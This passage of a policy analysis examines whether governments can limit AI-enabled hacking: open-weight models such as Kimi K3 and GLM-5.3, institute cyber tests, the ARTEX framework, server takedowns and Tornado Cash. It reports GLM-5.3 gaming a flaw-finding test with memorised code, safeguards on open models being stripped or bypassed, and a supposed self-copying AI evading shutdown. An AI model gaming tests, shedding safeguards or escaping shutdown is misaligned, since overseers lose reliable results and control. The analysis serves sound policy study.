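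Safety concerns explain the ban on malicious-code technology well, but not the draft's treatment of hosted models. A government mainly worried about foreign criminals would probably not leave their use of Chinese models out of the controls. That omission fits better with protecting trade secrets, because customers of hosted models never see the weights. But secrecy can't be the only aim, since the draft offers automatic approval for publishing those weights. China seems to want the influence that comes from free models while keeping the power to hold one back. It used the catalogue in a similar way in 2020, when the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets. China then added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale that included them.

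## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

China's draft would let officials hold a model back only until its developer published the weights. After that, the draft's exemption for public technology would apply, and nobody could collect all the copies anyway. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, take up about 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that much in under three and a half hours. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, so the model would stay in circulation even if Moonshot deleted its own copy.

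### What the developer gives up

In June Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, correct it and bring it back for every customer at once. Moonshot can no longer do this with Kimi K3 because it has published the model's weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could not have switched off other people's copies, monitored them for misuse or stopped someone from using them by closing an account. It could have released a corrected version, but attackers would have kept the old one.

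Developers also build some protection into the model itself by training it to decline harmful requests. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement, and it requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Terms like these give Moonshot a claim against a known company with revenue, but no recourse against a criminal running a private copy.

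Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas assume governments can act on the services of a small number of companies, and that models like Kimi K3 completely change this. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, but the argument holds regardless.

### Testing Kimi K3

How much this matters depends on what the published models can do. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They released their results on 23 July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

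The first test, ExploitBench, came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working exploit. The model must first reach the faulty code and make it crash. It must then read and write memory that should be off limits, and after that take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. The final step is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

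The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI had used for earlier models. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The table combines the institutes' results with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

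| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model for hacking until Kimi K3 beat it on both tests. Kimi K3 was still far behind the American models, especially at the top of the exploit ladder, where it never succeeded.

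Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

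A real target would be harder to attack. The simulated network had no staff defending it, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The lack of a penalty matters a great deal for a model that succeeds one time in ten, because in a real attack the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attempt. Every model faced the same conditions, though, so they cast more doubt on what Kimi K3 could do to a real company than on its ranking.

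For an ordinary criminal, the table probably overstates the American models' advantage. The institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on and often refuse hacking requests. Kimi K3 was tested with its safeguards on and still attempted both kinds of attack.

The institutes called their results preliminary, and could run only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model. Irregular, a security company, ran its own copy and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. In harder tests that involved finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no confirmed result. Irregular thought the model lacked reliability over a long operation more than basic knowledge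 of hacking.

### How far behind the open models are

AISI measures the capability lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on this second result because it comes from fewer tests. These comparisons, and similar ones for DeepSeek V4-Pro, produced the estimate of 4 to 7 months.

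Other estimates are similar. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6's. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open models lag by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

All of these comparisons used closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in capability. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump as quickly. In July, Kimi K3 failed at the top end of ExploitBench, which suggested that they might not.

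Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran it 410 times on ExploitBench and got a complete exploit in 50 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. The institutes' best models had succeeded on about half of the flaws, so the two sets of tests must have used different models or methods, and results can safely be compared only within each set. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free rival look dangerous, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

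The lag still looks longer for complete operations than for single flaws. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. Some scores for finding flaws may also be too high. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used its memory of the original code, which would not help it with software it had never seen. Irregular had found the same behavior in closed models, so this may not change the lag much.

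### What a control on closed models buys

A control on a closed model gains time only until an open-weight model catches up, so

*time gained = capability lag − time taken to impose the control.*

A control that applies from the day a closed model is released delays attackers by 4 to 7 months. If officials need three months to draft it, the delay shrinks to 1 to 4 months. The American rule on intrusion software came more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement, and a control that slow would not delay attackers at all. The letter to Anthropic arrived three days after Fable 5's release, early enough to preserve nearly all of the delay, but only because the department skipped the public process that might have exposed the order's flaws. A standing rule covering every new model from its first day would work as quickly without skipping that process. It would keep attackers a few months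 behind for as long as published models trailed closed ones, though attackers would still eventually get each capability.

The lag in months does not show how much weaker the attacker's tools are. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports a second AISI measure, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take, and in February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve some months later, then

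*closed-model task length ÷ open-model task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).*

If open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months, the closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and if the lag is seven months, about 2.8 times as long. Somebody limited to open-weight models could therefore give them tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can handle. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the February trend. If the doubling time for task length fell to three months, the same lags would give ratios of 2.5 to 5, so closed models can pull further ahead in ability even if the lag in months stays the same.

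Controls on hosted models might also lengthen the lag. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training data copied from its models would contain few examples of advanced hacking. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out, which makes the accusation harder to believe, although Moonshot could have used older Claude models. Whatever the cause, GLM-5.3 did not show the same weakness a month later.

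Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find software flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it only to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, reports that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived between four and five months after Mythos Preview. By then the organisations had a long list of flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it.

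In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network with no planted attack path in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI again tested the models without safeguards and the network without human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one should manage the same attack by about the middle of 2027.

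### Leaving the skill out before release

Developers cannot remove a skill from weights that are already public, so some try to avoid teaching it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October 2026, about a week after China published its draft controls. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had got into mid-training, which follows the first long pass over general text, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

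Moonshot then compared the result with a similar model trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while the other scored 90.5%. If the score is a simple success rate, filtering doubled the failures, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still succeeded about four times in five and did better than its predecessor. Attackers would therefore still gain from its release, though less than they would from the unfiltered model.

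Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, that would allow Moonshot to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one.

The modest effect is unsurprising, because writing an exploit takes much the same knowledge as debugging, and Moonshot wanted to sell a model that programs well. Moussouris had pointed to the same difficulty with Fable 5.

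Filtering could still be valuable if users could not undo it. The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text after removing material useful for biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than models given safeguards only at the end of training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

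Filtering will probably work less well against hacking, for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the initial training data, whereas Moonshot is reported to have filtered only later stages. Dangerous biology depends heavily on particular facts, which can be filtered out of training data, while hacking draws on general programming skill that Moonshot chose to keep. An agent with internet access can also look up published flaws and techniques during an attack, which is much like receiving them in the prompt.

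Even the same resistance would be a small obstacle to a well-funded group. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or one hundred-thousandth of the computing used for the largest Chinese models. The group would also need good training material and enough hardware to hold the whole model, and those requirements would probably stop more people than the computing would.

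A government that required safety tests before publication would therefore have to test how a model performs after further training as well as on release day. Z.ai's experience shows that a short check can achieve little. The company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

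### The defensive case for open weights

The features that make an open-weight model hard to control also make it dependable for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending records or details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. AISI notes that the provider cannot change or withdraw the model once people are using it. Defenders who relied on Fable 5 lost it for 18 days in June because of a letter to its maker, but they could not have lost GLM-5.2 that way. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to weights.

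Open models are cheaper too. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. A task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. Both criminals and security teams with small budgets can therefore check far more software for the same money.

Defenders have already used open models. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used models from Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. In July, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models. A hosted model might have been less useful, because its classifiers could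 have blocked the defenders' requests.

These cases show that open models help defenders, as even Anthropic accepts in its criticism of GLM-5.3, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two browser flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. An attacker who can do this needs to find only one organisation that has not installed the fix, while a defender has to find every weak point, repair it and check that the repair has broken nothing else. A cheaper model speeds up only part of the defender's work. The experts Metz interviewed expected more attacks in the short term and better defences later.

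The timing of a release changes this balance. If vetted defenders have already spent several months with a comparable closed model, they may have fixed many of the flaws that the open one would find. That helps most with widely used software, where Glasswing's partners concentrated. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The owners of such systems are unlikely to have been trusted partners, and the open model may be the first such tool they can use.

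## Hacking tools after publication, and software with no operator

An attacker with an open-weight model still needs an agent framework. A developer who regrets publishing one has no better chance of recalling it than Moonshot has of recalling Kimi K3. The developer of the ARTEX framework tried to recall it in October 2026.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free penetration-testing framework. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. Criminals were using it by August. On 8 October, 74 days after publication, the developer made the page unavailable. Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, quotes the developer's announcement that, because of the misuse, ARTEX would become closed source and have no further public releases.

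By then many other people had copies. Any GitHub user can make a fork, a separate copy of a project under their own account, and public forks remain after the original is deleted. The security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants by 24 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Infrawatch also saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, about a month after the removal. News of the October attacks may have attracted more users than the removal deterred.

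On 13 November the FBI issued a public warning, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, which cited more than 1,600 publicly discoverable consoles, the web pages from which operators run the tool. Shivam traces the figure to the security company Check Point, which found 2,557 systems that had hosted a console, 1,608 of them still publicly accessible. Another company, Censys, counted 1,465 exposed servers on 4 November, but estimated that they belonged to only about 815 installations and noted that legitimate researchers might run some of them. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* later put the number of internet addresses that might host ARTEX at about 4,100. These counts include honest testers and miss any console behind a firewall, so they don't measure how many criminals use the tool.

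The damage figures also need care. In October a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Some reports of the FBI warning said the group gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes these as attempted sign-ins, which matches Microsoft's account. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine.

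Most attempts therefore failed. Storm-0940 also tried to guess its way into 327 accounts at eight organisations, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that all of its more than 151,000 login attempts failed. But a success rate of around 5% is good enough for an attacker who can easily try hundreds of organisations. Successful attacks were often fast. The FBI found that some intruders gained administrator access within three hours of choosing a target.

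Speed also makes attackers easier to detect. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of activity stand out in a victim's records, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said much the same about such frameworks in general, and warned that later ones might be built for stealth. Detection by the victim may work against today's copies of ARTEX, but only if somebody is watching and can respond within hours.

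### What removal from a code host achieves

In March 2021 GitHub itself took down a working exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software, which criminals were already attacking. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. Three months later GitHub revised its policy to expressly allow dual-use security tools, but kept the power to restrict them when someone uses its service to support an active attack.

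That power is most useful when an attack depends on GitHub, as when malicious software fetches its instructions from a page there. Someone who has already downloaded ARTEX no longer needs the site. Removal can still stop casual newcomers from finding a tool, and it deprives existing users of updates unless someone else maintains the tool. It also hinders penetration testers and the defenders who study the code to recognise attacks.

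Attackers also have other frameworks. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* reports that criminals were using version 6.0 of HexStrike AI, another open-source tool, about two weeks after its release in 2025. Villager, which uses DeepSeek's models, had more than 10,000 downloads within months of its publication in July 2025, according to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* (2025). Other attackers use general-purpose software instead of purpose-built hacking tools. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one who ran DeepSeek through the Hermes Agent framework. Arete reports that in early 2026, months before ARTEX existed, an attacker using ordinary commercial AI services broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Microsoft found no new attack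 techniques in ARTEX, so attackers would not lose any particular ability without it.

Police have had some success against the tool's users. South Korean officers arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. It is harder to act against the person who attacked three of the country's largest banks and exposed the data of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike thought he was probably a 26-year-old in China, while Microsoft believed that the group that Arete links to the same attacks operates from Cambodia. South Korea would have to know which government to ask before it could request his arrest.

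In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook said that it owned ARTEX and began selling access to the closed version, ARTEX Pro. Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. Chinese officials could require ThreatBook to check its customers, and China's draft export controls might cover ARTEX Pro if it met their performance thresholds. Officials could do much less about the free forks.

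### Cobalt Strike: removing servers

Cobalt Strike had a similar problem long before ARTEX. Penetration testers use this commercial program to control computers they have broken into. Its American maker, Fortra, vets its customers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years, including in ransomware attacks on hospitals.

In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that hospitals use to share security information, obtained an order from a federal court in New York. It let them disrupt servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool, partly on the ground that the copies infringed copyright. In June 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led a larger effort, Operation Morpheus, with police from six other countries. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that in one week investigators flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies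 hosting them. By the end of that week the companies had taken down 593 of them, or 86%.

Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen online had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said the average time between finding a malicious server and removing it had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks elsewhere.

Removing servers worked better than removing code. Deleting a program from one website leaves every other copy working, but an attacker needs a particular server to stay online because the computers he has broken into contact it for instructions. Investigators can find that server by scanning the internet for its recognisable traits, and the company that hosts it usually has a business to protect. If the company disconnects the server, the attacker may lose access to all of those computers at once.

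The fall of 80% does not necessarily mean that criminals lost interest, however. In a steady state,

*servers online = new servers per week × average life of a server in weeks.*

Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks, so 500 are online at any time. If investigators cut the average life to one week, only 100 are online, a fall of 80%, although criminals are setting up as many as before. Victims still benefit, because criminals have less time to use each server. Fortra's figures cannot show how much of the fall came from quicker removal, from criminals giving up or from their moving to other tools.

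If police tried the same against ARTEX, American authorities could reach about half of the exposed servers without foreign help. Censys found 1,465 servers, including 726 in the United States, 387 in Hong Kong and 177 in mainland China. But a removal that takes a week is too slow for ARTEX. An operator who needs three hours per intrusion could complete 56 in a row during that week, then install a fresh copy elsewhere. Removal would work better against long campaigns such as Storm-0940's, which began in September and was still running in mid-October.

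The legal basis would also have to change. Fortra could object to unlicensed copies, but an open-source licence lets anyone copy the software. Investigators would instead have to show that someone was using a server for crime. This takes longer than recognising a pirated program, and it matters more because any given server may belong to an honest tester.

### Tornado Cash: a service without a server to seize

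Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, was harder for the US government to shut down than an attacker's server because its main programs run on every computer in the Ethereum network.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of payments with identical copies on thousands of computers. It also stores smart contracts, small programs that all those computers run in the same way. Anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next, but Tornado Cash, which started in 2019, breaks this trail by mixing deposits of equal size.

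Suppose a woman wants to move 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a new address without anyone seeing the connection.

1. Her software picks a secret number and computes a fingerprint of it, from which nobody can work out the secret.
2. She sends the 10 ether and the fingerprint to the smart contract, which adds the fingerprint to a public list.
3. She waits while other people deposit exactly 10 ether each.
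4. She sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she knows the secret behind one of the fingerprints without revealing which. A second code, also computed from the secret, stops her from withdrawing twice.
5. The contract checks the proof and pays 10 ether to the new address.

If the pool holds 500 deposits and there are no other clues, an observer has a 1 in 500 chance of matching her withdrawal to her deposit. Nobody has to approve her request or hold the money for her. In May 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main contracts, so they could not stop her even if a court ordered them to.

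The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from using the listed contracts. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts, and the main website went offline, but the contracts kept running. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it.

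### The Van Loon ruling

Six users sued the Treasury with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in a Texas trial court, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The case depended on whether the unchangeable contracts were "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others away from it. Nobody, including the people who wrote them, could keep others away from the contracts, so he concluded that the Treasury had gone beyond the statute. Willett accepted that the government had real concerns about North Korean money laundering, but said Congress would have to update the law.

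In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list. The following month the trial court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The ruling was fairly narrow and left the Treasury free to sanction people, companies and any contract that somebody still controls. Willett's argument would probably not protect model weights, because developers such as Moonshot claim rights over them and license them. But a government would gain little by winning on this point, because even if it froze Moonshot's assets, everyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3 could go on running it.

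### The developers

Prosecutors could reach two of the three founders. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible for what the software did, even though it ran automatically, because he had helped design it that way. He appealed, and left custody with an electronic tag in February 2025.

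American agents arrested Roman Storm in August 2023. At his trial in New York two years later, prosecutors stressed that the founders ran parts of the service, such as the website, and made money from the service. The jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on both. Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors also charged the third founder, Roman Semenov, but did not have him in custody.

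After the verdict but before Storm's request, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that merely writing code without bad intent was not a crime. He added that if software was truly decentralised and only the users controlled their money, the department would not bring new charges of the kind on which the jury had convicted Storm.

These cases may deter other developers, especially those who earn money from a service and live in a country that would arrest them. The cases had no effect on the contracts. Anonymous developers such as Autumn-27 have less to fear. The criminal offences that might apply to makers of hacking tools raise separate questions about intent.

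### Did the sanctions reduce use?

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that deposits into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at a longer period. It found an immediate and lasting effect on the volume of transactions and the variety of users, although the service never stopped.

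The loss of users matters because a mixer hides each deposit among the others. If honest people leave and the pool shrinks from 500 deposits to 50, an observer's chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit rises from 0.2% to 2%, and each remaining deposit looks more suspicious. Sanctions can therefore make a mixer less useful to criminals even if no criminal obeys them. Hacking tools do not have this weakness, since a copy of ARTEX works equally well for its owner however many other people stop using it.

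Blocking the transactions themselves was much less effective. Ethereum adds payments to its record in blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and the people who assemble a block can leave a payment out. In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter and colleagues found that operators trying to comply with the sanctions had produced 46% of blocks. The average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November.

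A simple formula explains why the wait was still so short. If a share *c* of blocks leaves out a transaction and the blocks are independent, then

*average wait = normal wait × 1 ÷ (1 − c).*

With *c* at 46%, the wait is about 1.85 times as long, very close to the rise the researchers measured. With *c* at 99%, it would be 100 times as long, or about 26 minutes, which is still a tolerable delay for someone laundering millions of dollars. Operation Morpheus disconnected 86% of the servers on its list and cut their operators off from their victims, whereas a refusal by 86% of Ethereum's block producers would have delayed a payment by less than two minutes.

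The Lazarus Group's behaviour shows the same difference. After the sanctions, it relied heavily on Sinbad, a mixer that ran on ordinary servers. Police in several countries seized Sinbad in November 2023. In March 2024 the analysis company Elliptic reported that the group had returned to Tornado Cash and sent more than $12 million through it.

### Could AI run the same way?

Tornado Cash can run on a blockchain because its contracts do very little computing, but a large AI model does far too much to run there. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which means at least 104 billion multiplications and as many additions. Ethereum counts one of each as eight units of computing. At the end of 2025 it allowed 60 million units per block, so a block had room for 7.5 million such pairs. Producing a single token would fill nearly 14,000 blocks and take the whole network almost two days,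 and storing the model there would be far harder.

An AI model has to run on computers whose owners choose to run it. The more realistic ways to decentralise AI are to share a model's weights, or to split the work of running or training it across many people's machines.

People already share model weights directly with one another. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but there was no central server to disconnect. A file stays available as long as the people online have all of its pieces between them. This may limit sharing of the largest models, since few people will use 1.5 terabytes of storage to share a file with strangers, though one committed person or company is enough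 to keep it available.

A model can also be split across volunteers' computers, though it runs slowly. *Petals* (Borzunov et al., 2022) showed how. Each computer holds a few of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that every token passes through in order, and sends its result to the next computer. The last one produces a token, and the process starts again. The Petals project reported up to 6 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

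Larger models need longer chains. Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 63 home computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each. If sending a result from one computer to the next takes 20 milliseconds, each token takes about 1.3 seconds for the transfers alone. AISI gave its agents up to 100 million tokens for an attack. Models read tokens much faster than they write them, but even if only a tenth of those tokens were output, writing them at that speed would take about five months.

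By comparison, the hosted model GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to complete a successful run on AISI's hardened network. A pool can serve many users at once, and shorter chains of better machines would be faster, but a single attack would still be slow.

Pooled training has also moved beyond the laboratory. Normally the machines training a model exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Douillard and colleagues (2023) introduced DiLoCo, a method that lets each group of machines work alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. In their tests it cut communication by a factor of 500 with little or no loss of quality. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo and machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens.

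By the rule of thumb used for the Chinese models, training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the computing used for the largest of them. In March 2026 another project, Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could join, trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, or about a fortieth of the largest Chinese model's total. But INTELLECT-1 ran on at most 14 groups of eight data-centre chips, which are expensive machines with identifiable owners, rather than on a network of home computers.

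Attackers have little need for pooled training while companies keep publishing strong models, because removing a published model's safeguards takes far less computing than training a new one. Pooled training would matter more if governments persuaded every leading developer to stop publishing models, but the volunteers doing it would still have to close a large gap in computing, data and skill.

Pooled inference is similarly unattractive to a criminal who can rent a server and run a private copy of a model. Trellix, a security company, points out that no model provider can monitor or ban him there. He also avoids the delay of pooled inference.

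An AI system with no operator would be more alarming. It would pay for its own computing and copy itself to new machines when somebody shut one down. The ARTEX campaigns had human operators. The framework carried out the steps, but people chose the targets, supplied the model and kept the servers running. A system without an operator would still need computers and a way to pay for them, and unlike Tornado Cash, it could not rely on a whole financial network to run it routinely.

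## Cloud, chips, hosts and payments: regulating the firms in between

People who run hacking tools usually get their computers, models, internet connections and payment services from ordinary companies. A government can often reach these companies even when the attacker and the tool's author are abroad or anonymous, and one order can affect thousands of customers. But this works only if the company can recognise a bad customer, and each kind of company has different information about its customers.

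| Company | What it can normally see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer, the quantity and the delivery address | Large purchases |
| Cloud provider | The account, the payment and the machines rented, but rarely the work done on them | Use of its servers |
| Provider of a hosted model | Every request and answer | Single requests or whole accounts |
| Routing service, which passes requests on to many models | The requests and the account that sent them | Access through its service |
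| Model host, which stores weights for download | The files and the number of downloads | Future downloads from its site |
| Payment processor | The payer or wallet, the seller and the amount | Payments to a seller |
| Internet provider | Which sites its own customers visit | Those customers' access to a site |

Only model providers and routing services normally see what a customer asks a model to do. The others have to guess from indirect signs, such as a complaint from a victim.

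### How much hardware an attacker needs

Chips are an obvious place to start, because nobody can copy them like software. How much a control on chips would achieve depends on how many an attacker needs. For the weights alone,

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.*

A model with 3 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as Kimi K3. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights need at least 11 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and H200s often come in servers of eight, so an operator would probably use two servers, or 16 chips. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 gigabytes, which fits on one good desktop graphics card with memory left over.

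Millions of people own such cards for gaming, so no rule on chips or cloud computing will keep small models from attackers. Two H200 servers cost several hundred thousand dollars, but an attacker can rent them or pay someone else to run the model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a reseller, CloseRouter, that offered Z.ai's GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. At the reseller's price, 100 million input tokens would cost about $5.

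Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Rules on chips or cloud computing can therefore have the most effect on training and on companies that run a large model for many customers at once, but very little effect on one attacker running one copy.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

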